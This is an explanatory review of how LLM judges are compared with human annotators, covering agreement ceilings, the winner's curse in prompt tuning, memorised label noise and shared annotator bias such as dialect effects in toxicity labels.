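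$$\text{average annotator accuracy} \le \sqrt{\text{average agreement between annotators}}$$

Strictly, the average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which loosens the bound when there are few annotators.

The model's agreement with the gold label is a lower bound on its accuracy, under a second assumption that when the gold label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as to repeat the wrong one. The model passes if its lower bound exceeds the annotators' upper bound.

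On a dataset where people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the annotators' bound was 87.9%. The best model matched the gold labels on 91.9% of 10,000 items, which gave 99.99% confidence that it had exceeded the bound. In classifying sentiment as positive or negative, the best model scored 97.1% against a bound of 93.9%, but the confidence was only 62% because the difference was smaller and there were fewer items (1,821). With five grades of sentiment, the best model reached 59.1%, below the bound of 66.0%.

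The second assumption is the one most likely to fail for tuned judges. It held when Xu and colleagues tested it on pictures of coloured shapes, where they knew the right answers. But their models detected and counted the shapes without learning from the annotators' answers. A judge tuned on human labels is much more likely to repeat human errors.

The certificate is wrong in this invented example. Suppose 20% of replies are harmless but written in a dialect that leads each annotator to call them toxic 70% of the time. Annotators label the other replies correctly 98% of the time. A perfectly tuned judge always gives the label that most of the annotator pool would choose, and the gold label is the majority vote of five annotators.

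| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 88.5% |
| Judge's agreement with one annotator | 92.4% |
| Judge's agreement with the gold label | 96.7% |
| Upper bound on the annotators' accuracy | 94.1% |
| Annotators' actual accuracy | 84.4% |
| Judge's actual accuracy | 80.0% |

The judge passes, although it is less accurate than the average annotator. Annotators get 30% of the dialect labels right, while the judge gets all of them wrong. The judge also passes under the looser version of the bound, which is 95.3% here. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some labels known to be correct to check the assumptions, but that is hard for toxicity because people would first have to agree on what counts as correct.

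Shared bias is not a problem if the goal is to learn what a group thinks, because the group's average opinion is then the right answer by definition. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, studied this case with 120 online comments. They asked LLMs what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic, then compared the answers with ratings from people in that group, which the models had not seen. One LLM estimate was more accurate than one person's estimate for all three groups. For women's opinions, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

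Matching a few human labels at estimating a group's opinion is easier than it may seem, because a few yes-or-no labels give only a rough estimate of a percentage. If 70% of a group find a comment toxic, a single label has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the average of four labels has 0.21/4, or about 0.05. An LLM that is always wrong by 23 percentage points does equally well. Asking the same LLM again helps little, because most of its error is bias. More labels from the group, however, keep improving the estimate.

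The LLMs' advantage also depends on the group. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, the LLM that Amin and colleagues tested made larger errors as the target group became more specific, and its errors were generally larger for less common groups. People were better than most LLMs at predicting how men's and non-binary people's ratings of a comment would differ. Where the LLMs did better than people, tuning to these labels cannot explain it, because Amin and colleagues did not tune them.

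### When the lead is suspect

In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026) compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that software can compare. Across 16 datasets, people averaged 77.6% and the best model 80.1%. El Assadi and colleagues warn that when benchmarks reward models for fitting labels on which people disagree, developers may focus on reproducing quirks of the annotation.

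The paper's main examples are tasks with very low human agreement. In one, annotators named the emotion in a short text. Their kappa was 0.39, and they matched the dataset's labels only 45.8% of the time. The paper compares this with 87.1% for the best model, but its main results give 87.1% as that model's average over four English datasets, so the figure for emotion alone may be different.

In another task, people sorted 30 research papers into groups of their own choosing. Two annotators' groupings matched no better than chance. People scored 49.2% against the official subject categories, and the best model scored 84.6%. A person who files a paper on audio-visual learning under audio loses points if the official category is vision, even though that choice is not an error.

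Fitting random noise cannot explain such high scores on items a model has not seen. The labels must follow some repeatable pattern that these annotators did not share. That pattern could be the construct the labels are meant to measure or a convention of whoever made the dataset. El Assadi and colleagues suspect that models reproduce label patterns from their training data. Their annotators had no access to the labels, and many of the datasets had no detailed public guidelines.

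They also take it as a warning sign that models do best, relative to people, where people agree least. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the simulations by Richie and colleagues the model's lead also grew as the annotators diverged, even though its answers were only a compromise between theirs. The overall gap of 2.5 points is weak evidence too. Each task had 20 to 50 items, and the annotators, two for English and one for other languages, were all co-authors of the paper. The 80.1% figure is also the highest score among 13 models.

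Machine translation researchers have debated this problem in more detail. They use automatic metrics to score translations, and judge the metrics by their agreement with human raters. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked human raters alongside the metrics. They took one set of expert ratings as the gold standard and scored the other human raters and the metrics against it. To avoid inflating human agreement, they made sure no rater contributed to more than one set.

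The metrics often did as well as people or better. On English–German translations from 2022, the metric MetricX-23-XXL scored 59.3% for matching how the gold ratings ranked translations of the same text. Two other sets of human ratings, made with the same method as the gold ratings, scored 55.6% and 61.1%. On English–Spanish translations from 2024, the best metric scored 69.2%, while a human evaluator using a less detailed method scored 63.8%.

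Proietti and colleagues nevertheless think it premature to claim parity, and one of their results supports their caution. A metric that assesses only a translation's fluency ranked level with a human evaluator on one measure and above that evaluator on another. A fluent translation can have the wrong meaning, so this metric is not a better judge of translation in general. Proietti and colleagues suggest that the translations in the test may have differed mainly in small points of fluency.

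They also note that a metric could rank above an expert because it matches the habits of the particular raters behind the gold standard. In 2024, Finkelstein and colleagues optimised a metric to do this, and it reached exceptionally high agreement. One proposed remedy is better labels. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that progress requires annotations from skilled linguists as well as better rating methods.

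### How recent papers read the numbers

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label steps in AI agents' work, for example as hypotheses, tests or evidence, and the links between those steps. Three experts checked a sample of 25 records. They agreed with the model on 95.7% of labels and with each other on 92.6%. The paper concludes that the model performs within the range of expert judgment.

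However, the experts reviewed the model's labels instead of labelling the steps themselves, and they marked nearly all of the labels correct. The arithmetic of this design favours the model. If two reviewers each reject 5% of the labels, with no overlap, each agrees with the model on 95% of labels but with the other reviewer on only 90%.

One reviewer accepted 92.8% of the step labels and another accepted 99.3%. They agreed on 92.1%, which is what their agreement would be if they had no rejections in common. Overall, the reviewers' kappa with each other was only 0.067. The paper treats an adjusted kappa of 0.853 as the better measure, but with two categories that statistic is just twice the percent agreement minus one, so it adds no information beyond the percent agreement.

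The numbers support the claim that these experts seldom objected to the model's labels, but they don't show that the experts would have chosen the same labels independently. The experts also hardly agreed on which labels were wrong. Other experts might object more often, because an expert had revised the prompts until the labels matched that expert's own reading.

Chowdhury and colleagues instead treated human agreement as a ceiling. Their judge of website suggestions had a kappa of 0.48, which they describe as 67% of the experts' 0.724. The experts' kappa before their debate was 0.38, and the same judge would appear to exceed human agreement if compared with that figure.

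Neither comparison is sound, because the judge's kappa is with a majority vote and the experts' kappas are with each other. In the earlier example, two people had a kappa of 0.36 with each other, similar to the experts'. One person had a kappa of 0.48 with the majority vote of three other people, and the best possible model had 0.79. If that example is a fair guide, the judge is about as good as one more expert working alone and could still improve a lot. A newer model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.59. But the experts rated only 43 suggestions, so the 95% interval around the judge's kappa of 0.48 is roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

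Agreement among models is even weaker evidence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had five LLM judges rate emotional support from chatbots. They report an agreement of about 0.84 for the five together, which they say meets or exceeds a human ceiling of about 0.45. On a separate set of human conversations, the correlation between judges and people was only about 0.40. Judges with the same bias would agree strongly with each other, so the 0.84 shows that the judges are consistent but not that their ratings are valid.

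### What would separate the explanations

Agreement above the human level does not by itself show that a model is better than people or that it is overfitted. For a fair comparison, the model and an additional person should be scored against the same gold labels, which that person should not have helped make. The interpretation also depends on whether anyone tuned the model on these annotators' labels and whether the labels are meant to measure the annotators' opinions or something else.

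It helps to split the results by how much people agree, because a model may beat people only where the gold labels are least certain. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority view of five other radiologists as the gold label. When the task was to spot medical devices and the five had split three to two, the models had an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of about 0.76, against 0.72 for the three radiologists being tested. Where the five were unanimous, those three scored 0.98, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 were more than 0.22 behind.

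Splitting the items by how much annotators agree cannot reveal a bias that all of them share, because a shared bias does not make them disagree. Detecting one requires different annotators or a criterion that does not depend on the labels. The table shows the results to expect if a single explanation accounts for the model's lead.

| Test | Model averages out noise and measures better | Model has fitted random noise | Model has learned a shared bias |
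|---|---|---|---|
| New items, same kind of annotator | Lead remains | Lead shrinks | Lead remains |
| New items, annotators without the suspected bias | Lead remains | Lead shrinks | Lead shrinks |
| Outside criterion for the construct | Model tracks it better than one annotator does | No advantage from the fitted noise | Model may track it worse than one annotator does |

A smaller lead with different annotators is not conclusive, because they may have biases of their own or understand the instructions differently.

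## How does tuning fit the random noise in labels?

Tuning can fit random noise by selection or by memorisation. In selection, a team tries many prompts on the same labelled items and keeps the one with the highest score, which favours prompts that match the noise by chance. In memorisation, training stores the labels of individual items in the model, including the annotators' mistakes.

### The best of 50 prompts

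Suppose a team writes 50 prompts for a toxicity judge, and every one of them would agree with the gold labels on 75% of all replies. The team tests them on 200 labelled replies. Each measured agreement then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} = 0.031$$

or 3.1 percentage points. If the 50 errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest will be about 2.25 standard errors above zero on average, according to values tabulated by Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. The best prompt will therefore score about 75 + 2.25 × 3.1 = 82%. On new replies it will agree 75% of the time, like the other 49.

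Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The table shows the expected excess, in percentage points, when every prompt has a true agreement of 75%.

| Prompts tried | 50 items | 200 items | 800 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Some of this luck comes from which replies are in the set, and some from noise in their labels. The annotators in the earlier example each pick the pool's majority label with probability 0.8, so a prompt that agrees with 75% of their individual labels must be giving the majority label on about 92% of replies. If the team could test the prompt against the majority labels, the standard error would be 2.0 points instead of 3.1. Noise also makes real differences between prompts look smaller. A prompt that is 5 points better at giving the majority label gains only 3 points of measured agreement.

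The figure of 82% is too high for most real searches, because prompts for the same task tend to give the same answers. A lucky set of labels then raises all their scores together, and two prompts' scores can differ only because of the replies on which their answers differ. If the prompts' errors were independent, any two of the 50 would differ on 37.5% of replies. If they differ on only 10%, the winner's expected score falls from 82% to about 78.6%.

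Viakhirev and colleagues measured this effect with eight configurations of one language model, which varied in randomness, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. When they scored all eight on the same 64 questions from a multiple-choice benchmark, the highest score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.09 points on average. When they gave each configuration its own eight questions, the average excess was 18.87 points. Using one-eighth as many questions per configuration explains a factor of 2.8 in the increase, and much of the rest arises because some configurations got easier questions than others by chance.

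With the 64 shared questions, the chosen configuration was on average 0.44 points less accurate than the best one available. Selection can distort the reported score a lot and still pick a configuration that is close to the best.

Fitting the noise does more harm when the tuning set is very small. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right, but their accuracy differed by more than 8 points on 120 other items. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports that prompts chosen on a small slice of data beat the average candidate by a median of only 1.7 points on unused data.

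### Repeated revision

Teams usually revise their current best prompt, test the revision on the same items and keep it if the score goes up. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied this process with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items that the process never used.

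The final score was 13 to 20 points above the held-out accuracy with 16 selection items, depending on the model and task, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. The gap grew over the rounds. For versions accepted in the first round, the score overstated the improvement by 9.1 points on average with 16 items, and after 11 to 20 rounds the accumulated overstatement was 13.6 points.

It grew less than one might expect from 80 attempts, perhaps because an instruction that scores well by luck is hard to replace. Later versions have to beat its inflated score on the same items. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

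Revising a prompt is riskiest when the prompt is already good. In the runs where Hu and Tang checked every version, only 4% to 39% of new versions after the first round were real improvements. In another experiment, they started from a competent instruction and used 16 items. The reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

All these tasks had settled answers, such as the solution to a maths problem, so the luck came mainly from which items were in the set. Noisy labels would probably make the inflation worse.

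### What automatic prompt search changes

In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) used several search methods to tune an LLM judge's prompt on FairBotBench, the online-shop conversations described earlier. The reference was the mean of three annotators' scores on the 1–5 scale. Each method searches for a prompt that brings the judge's scores closer to that mean on a small development set.

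| Method | What it changes | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The wording of the prompt | A language model reads the judge's past results and proposes revisions. Promising ones go from a batch of 16 items to a development set of up to 40. GEPA keeps several prompts that do well on different items. |
| SIMBA | Adds a rule or changes the examples | It tests a small population of prompts on batches of 8 or 16 items, over several rounds. |
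| Rubric synthesis | Only the scoring rubric | A stronger model writes six new rubrics and revises the current one in six ways. The best of these twelve and the current rubric on 5, 16 or 32 items wins. |
| Example selection | Which labelled replies the prompt shows | It tries different sets of up to 16 examples on batches of 8 or 16 items. |

Rubric synthesis has the 50-prompt problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the thirteen rubrics are equally good and the judge's error on a single item has a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure). If the rubrics' errors were independent, the average error of the best-scoring rubric would look about 0.37 points too small with 5 items and 0.15 with 32. The real understatement is smaller because the rubrics share most of their answers, but it could still matter because the judges' average error in this study was only about 0.5.

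Kleinkop and colleagues fed each judge a stream of 500 replies and usually paused up to six times to tune the prompt on replies it had already rated. They then scored the new prompt on the replies that followed. This is a good safeguard because a prompt that fitted only the noise in past labels would gain nothing on later ones. Among 23 configurations, each averaged over three runs, the lowest average error was about 0.48 with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge and about 0.50 with Gemma 4. Both figures were selected as the best of 23 results, and the researchers treat them as a screening exercise rather than a ranking.

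They also tested abrupt changes in the mix of scores in the stream. The table shows the median reduction in error compared with the untuned prompt, for the GPT judge on one type of stream. Negative numbers mean tuning made the judge worse.

| Method | Before the change | Just after | After the next tuning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric synthesis (16 items) | 55% | −78% | −106% | 36% |
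| GEPA | 46% | −9% | −10% | 27% |
| GEPA, then example selection | 57% | 14% | 24% | 19% |
| Example selection | 12% | 12% | 12% | 7% |

Random noise can't be the main explanation for the collapse of rubric synthesis. Before the change, the tuned rubric had more than halved the error on replies not used to tune it, so it reflected a real pattern in that part of the stream, but it stopped applying after the change. Kleinkop and colleagues say this is consistent with specialisation to earlier feedback, but that their experiments do not establish overfitting as the cause. *TextReg* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which optimised prompts grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions that do not carry over to related tasks.

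Kleinkop and colleagues describe their feedback as idealised. It arrives immediately for every reply, and they treat it as correct. Real users' feedback would be sparse, late, noisy and contradictory. The mean of three annotators' labels does contain noise, but the study has no cleaner labels to measure how much the prompts fit that noise.

A search method's own score can greatly overstate how much a prompt has improved. GEPA returns the prompt that scores best on its validation items. When Hu and Tang gave it 16 validation items for sorting bank customers' questions, the validation score rose by 18.8 points, but held-out accuracy rose by only 1.2. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA on a system that writes research reports with citations. An LLM-scored reward rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on 24 validation tasks, but only from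 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about other topics.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were an answer key copied from the training questions, but the key does not seem to explain the gap, because it did not raise the reward even on the questions it answered.

### Label errors in prompt examples

A labelled example in a prompt influences every rating the judge gives, so a mistake in its label can affect them all. If a prompt contains eight examples, each labelled by one of the annotators from the earlier example, the chance that at least one label goes against the pool's majority is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If each label is instead the majority vote of three annotators, the chance is still 58%.

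Wrong labels in examples can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on eight classification tasks. The model's average accuracy was 69.5% without examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled examples, and 52.8% when the researchers systematically flipped the labels. Systematic flipping is far more severe than an occasional labelling error. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), small models trained on an artificial task could often reproduce the example labels, including the 20% that were flipped, and still classify new items perfectly. A judge may therefore tolerate one bad example among eight, particularly if the rubric contradicts it.

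Searching for the best set of examples adds selection error. A mislabelled example may be chosen because it leads the judge to reproduce similar mistakes in the development labels, or because the set it belongs to scored well by chance. Kleinkop and colleagues kept the chosen examples out of the development set so that a prompt could not score well simply by repeating the answers it contains, but random errors in the remaining labels can still affect which set is chosen.

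### Memorising wrong labels

Fine-tuning can fit noise in many more ways than choosing among a few dozen prompts can, because it can adjust millions or billions of numbers. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on completely random labels, and the networks learned to reproduce those labels perfectly. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which only some of the labels were corrupted. The network eventually matched nearly all the training labels it was given, while its accuracy on correctly labelled test images first rose and then fell. Final test accuracy was lower when the researchers had corrupted more labels.

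Training reduces the gap between the model's answers and the labels. Learning patterns that hold across many items usually reduces this gap fastest, so a model tends to learn them first. Most of the remaining error then comes from items whose labels break those patterns. If training continues, the model can lower that error only by using details of those items' text to fit them as exceptions.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) reported this order in language models that learned arithmetic from data with some wrong answers. For example, the training data might give 7143 as the sum of 3012 and 2473. At first the models gave the correct answer, 5485, even though they had never seen it paired with that question. By step 4,000 they were right on nearly all the questions with wrong labels. Later they memorised the wrong answers but remained almost perfect on new questions.

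Memorising a slip therefore doesn't always make a model worse on other items. But it makes agreement with the training labels unreliable as a measure of quality, because each slip the model repeats counts as a correct answer.

Stopping early should prevent memorisation if the model learns the general pattern first, but it does not always do so. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models trained on another kind of arithmetic fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones. The researchers suggest that when each update uses all the data at once, as theirs did, each wrong label can influence the model more than each correct one. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) found that stopping early helped smaller or shallower models but had no visible benefit for the larger, deeper image networks, which reached their best test performance after memorising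 everything. That seems to conflict with the decline in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, perhaps because the networks or training methods differed.

Another option is to adjust only a small number of parameters. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which methods that do this generally handled label noise better than full fine-tuning when 20% to 60% of the labels were wrong. These methods have less capacity to memorize exceptions. They include prompt tuning, which covers soft prompts like those of Janusko and colleagues.

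None of these experiments used subjective labels. Arithmetic errors are random and clearly wrong, but people's mistakes in labeling toxicity probably cluster on borderline replies, where a wrong label stands out less from the pattern.

### Two checks on tuned judges

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, tuned an LLM judge for a research assistant at the drug company AstraZeneca. Five experts rated the assistant's answers to 30 questions for completeness, relevance, clarity and whether the assistant stayed within its intended scope. The team used 20 questions for tuning, which produced a prompt with eight labelled examples, and the other 10 for checking. Each of the judge's ratings scored 1 if it matched the experts' majority vote, 0.5 if it was one step off and 0 if it was further off. The average score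 rose from 0.800 to 0.862.

Ten questions with four ratings each make 40 ratings, so the improvement amounts to five ratings moving one step closer to the experts. Even if no rating moved away, a sign test on five changes gives p = 0.06. That test also treats the four ratings of one answer as independent, which they probably aren't.

The untuned judge's starting score of 0.80 on the ten check questions is also puzzling. Over all 30 questions, it missed the majority vote on 16 of 120 ratings, each time by one step, which gives a score of 0.93. It could have scored 0.80 on the check questions only if all 16 misses fell there, or if the team calculated the two scores differently. The main concern is that ten questions are too few to tell whether tuning helped. Overfitting is less of a concern because the team reports only one tuned version.

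The faithfulness judge in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, which rates whether a text sticks to the data it describes, had a much larger check. The researchers revised its prompt on 540 items using DeepSeek V4 Pro, froze it, and only then labelled another 108 items. They also ran the finished prompt on other models.

| Judge | Kappa on the 540 tuning items | Kappa on the 108 new items |
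|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (used for tuning) | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |

If the new items had been harder or their labels noisier, every judge's kappa should have fallen, but only DeepSeek's fell sharply. The most likely explanation is that the researchers had fitted the prompt to DeepSeek's particular mistakes on the 540 items. This can happen even with that many items if people keep revising the prompt to fix individual disagreements.

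Some doubt remains because 108 is still a small sample. DeepSeek's exact agreement fell from 54.8% to 48.1%, a difference of only about 1.3 standard errors. Each item also had a single final label, so some of the disagreement may come from annotator error.

### Separating the search from the score

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend splitting the labelled items into three parts:

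- Explore, with 10–20% of the items. Researchers read the judge's errors and rewrite the prompt as often as they like. They expect to overfit here.
- Select, with 40–60%. They compare a fixed list of prompts on the same items and keep the best. After seeing these results, they make no more changes.
- Evaluate, with 20–30%. They test the chosen prompt and report this score.

The winner's score in the Select part is still too high, but the luck that raised it does not affect its score in the Evaluate part. Suppose the team with 50 prompts has 1,000 labelled replies and splits them into 150, 550 for Select and 300 for Evaluate. If errors are independent, the winner would score about 79% in Select. Its expected score in Evaluate is the true 75%, with a standard error of 2.5 points.

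Trying fewer prompts also reduces the excess, but slowly. Going from 50 prompts to 5 roughly halves it, about the same reduction as quadrupling the number of items. Fang and colleagues also advise researchers to decide in advance what level of agreement their purpose requires, and to stop revising when they reach it. In fine-tuning, the equivalent is to stop training when agreement on a separate set of items peaks. The peak score is slightly too high because the same items are used to choose the stopping point.

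More labels per item make the gold labels less noisy, which helps most when a label will appear in a prompt or a model might memorise it. Labelling new items can be a better use of the same money when the goal is to choose between prompts. With the annotators from the earlier example, taking the majority vote of three labels per item makes a real difference between two prompts look about 1.3 times as large, while labelling three times as many items once each reduces the standard error by a factor of 1.7.

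### When held-out labels are enough

Held-out labels can reveal fitting to random noise, but not to a bias the annotators share. When Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on only 64 items not used for selection, the reported gain was no longer too high on average. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains teams report. Measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items.

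The training and test items must also not overlap in content. Lumer and colleagues put each topic entirely in one set or the other, so that facts copied from a training question could not help with a test question. Replies from one conversation, or several answers to the same question, should likewise stay in the same set.

Reusing held-out labels makes them unreliable as a test most quickly when the optimiser sees them. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a prompt optimiser reached 95.3% accuracy when the researchers gave it the test examples as feedback, and 73.4% when they withheld them. Looking only at the score introduces less bias, but the bias grows with repeated use. If a team tests ten revisions on the same 200 held-out replies and reports the best score, that score is expected to be up to 4.7 points too high, as shown in the table at the start of this section.

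Choosing once between a few options on a large test set inflates the score very little. When Janusko and colleagues chose between two starting points using their 1,941 test replies, luck would have added about half a percentage point at most to an agreement rate near 75%.

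## How does tuning fit biases that annotators share?

Annotators who share a bias make the same mistake on the same kinds of text, so a held-out test that uses their labels doesn't expose it. The shared mistake also raises both the measured reliability of the labels and the agreement ceiling.

### How a worse measure gets a better score

Suppose the average toxicity ratings of a set of replies have a total variance of 0.8: 0.5 from the construct, 0.2 from a shared bias independent of it, and 0.1 from random noise. A model that tracks only the construct correlates with the ratings at √(0.5/0.8), or 0.79. A model that also learns the bias correlates with them at √(0.7/0.8), or 0.94, the highest correlation possible, but it correlates with the construct at only √(0.5/0.7), or 0.85.

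| What the model has learned | Correlation with the ratings | Correlation with the construct |
|---|---|---|
| Construct only | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Construct and half the bias | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Construct and all of the bias | 0.94 | 0.85 |

As a model learns more of the bias, it gains less agreement with the ratings and loses more correlation with the construct. Learning the first half of the bias raises the correlation with the ratings by 0.11 and lowers the correlation with the construct by 0.05. Learning the second half raises the correlation with the ratings by only 0.03 and lowers the correlation with the construct by 0.11.

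Fresh labels from the same pool would give the same correlations, on average, as the original ones. Doubling the number of annotators would halve the noise and raise the correlation with the ratings to 0.82 for the unbiased model and 0.97 for the biased one, so the biased model would still score higher. If the new annotators did not have the bias, the order would reverse, with the unbiased model correlating with their ratings at 0.91 and the biased one at 0.77.

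Prompt selection picks up shared bias as easily as fine-tuning does. In the earlier invented example, 20% of replies were harmless but written in a dialect that led each annotator to call them toxic 70% of the time. Suppose two prompts differ only in how the judge treats those replies, and the gold label is the majority vote of five annotators. The prompt that calls all those replies toxic matches the gold label on 84% of them, while the prompt that correctly calls them harmless matches on 16%. Over the whole set, the worse prompt's agreement with the gold labels is 13 percentage points higher. Because this lead comes from the annotators' shared bias, a larger tuning set makes the team more certain to choose the worse prompt.

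A model can learn a bias only if its input contains what triggers that bias. Dialect shows in the text, so a model can learn annotators' bias about it. If annotators also saw the writer's photograph and reacted to it, a judge model that reads only text would miss most of that effect.

### Mistakes with a pattern

*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) showed by simulation that the effect of annotators' mistakes depends on whether they form a pattern. Each simulated dataset had 3,000 items, each with a five-valued feature and a correct label chosen from five. The researchers corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator, trained a neural network on 2,000 items, and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored it once against the corrupted labels, as a real team would have to, and once against the correct ones. They repeated this for eight strengths of the link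 between feature and label, with 200 levels of corruption that gave kappas from 0 to 1.

When the mistakes in the labels were random, they had little effect on what the network learned. Its measured accuracy was lower than its true accuracy, because it was sometimes right where the test label was wrong. This held even when the annotators' kappa was very low.

When the annotator instead overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was too high below a certain kappa. That threshold was about 0.55 when the feature predicted the correct label very strongly. When the feature was a moderate or strong predictor, measured accuracy was already too high at kappas between 0.67 and 0.8, a range that researchers in the field commonly tolerated. When it was a weak predictor, the threshold could be above 0.8, probably because the network had little else to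 learn. If an annotator gave every item the rarest label, the network could match every test label while being right about 17% of the time.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether their labels are related. If the disagreements are random, the labels should be unrelated. In the simulation, annotators overused the same label on different items, which lowered kappa and left a detectable pattern in the disagreements. But annotators who all react to the same dialect in the same way would mostly agree on items written in it, so kappa could stay high and there would be few disagreements to test.

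In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) proposed testing models only on items that all annotators label alike. They assume that annotators agree on easy items and label hard ones by coin flip, so unanimous labels are mostly reliable and become more reliable with more annotators. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items (a kappa of 0.8), up to 13.8% of those agreements could be due to chance. With five annotators and 660 unanimous items, at most 5% could be.

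This is a sensible way to remove noise, but its assumption fails when annotators share a bias. In the dialect example, five annotators would be unanimous on about 17% of the harmless dialect replies, and 99% of those labels would be wrong.

### Learning who wrote the item

One annotator's habit can behave like a shared bias if that person supplies much of both the tuning set and the held-out set. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested for this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using three datasets written by crowdworkers. The crowdworkers wrote multiple-choice questions for OpenBookQA (5,457 examples by 84 people) and CommonsenseQA (11,096 by 132). For MNLI (402,517 by 380), they wrote sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither.

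The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on each dataset. Adding the writer's identity to each input raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, although the CommonsenseQA gain could be chance (p = 0.12). BERT could also often identify the writer from the text alone. Its F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive writers in CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 for those in MNLI.

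Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples from writers whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five writers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy dropped in about half the cases, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI. The OpenBookQA test sets had only about 40 to 130 questions each, but accuracy dropped on all five.

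To check whether the new writers' questions were harder, the researchers held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's items into the training set. This should have made little difference if the items were inherently hard, but on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, possibly because that dataset is far larger and less dominated by a few writers.

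These people wrote the items and did not rate them, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about toxicity judges. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite some similar evidence for labels, from a 2008 study by Reidsma and op den Akker. In that study, a classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with that annotator's test labels than with another annotator's. Splitting items at random between tuning and testing would have hidden this difference, because both parts would have reflected the same person's habits.

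### Dialect in toxicity labels

The best-documented shared bias in toxicity labels concerns African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

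A correlation like this could arise without any bias if the tweets in the dialect happened to be ruder. The smaller collection came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, which could easily have skewed the sample. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets, five annotators per tweet, and different people in each condition. Annotators were asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. Those given no information about dialect answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for those told about the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider the writer's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the difference comes from how people read them. The experiment does not show which figure is right, because some annotators may have said "yes" less often to avoid seeming prejudiced.

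Classifiers trained on these labels learned the pattern and exaggerated it. This table shows the results for the smaller collection.

| Tweets | Agreement with the labels | Tweets not labelled offensive that the classifier called offensive |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |

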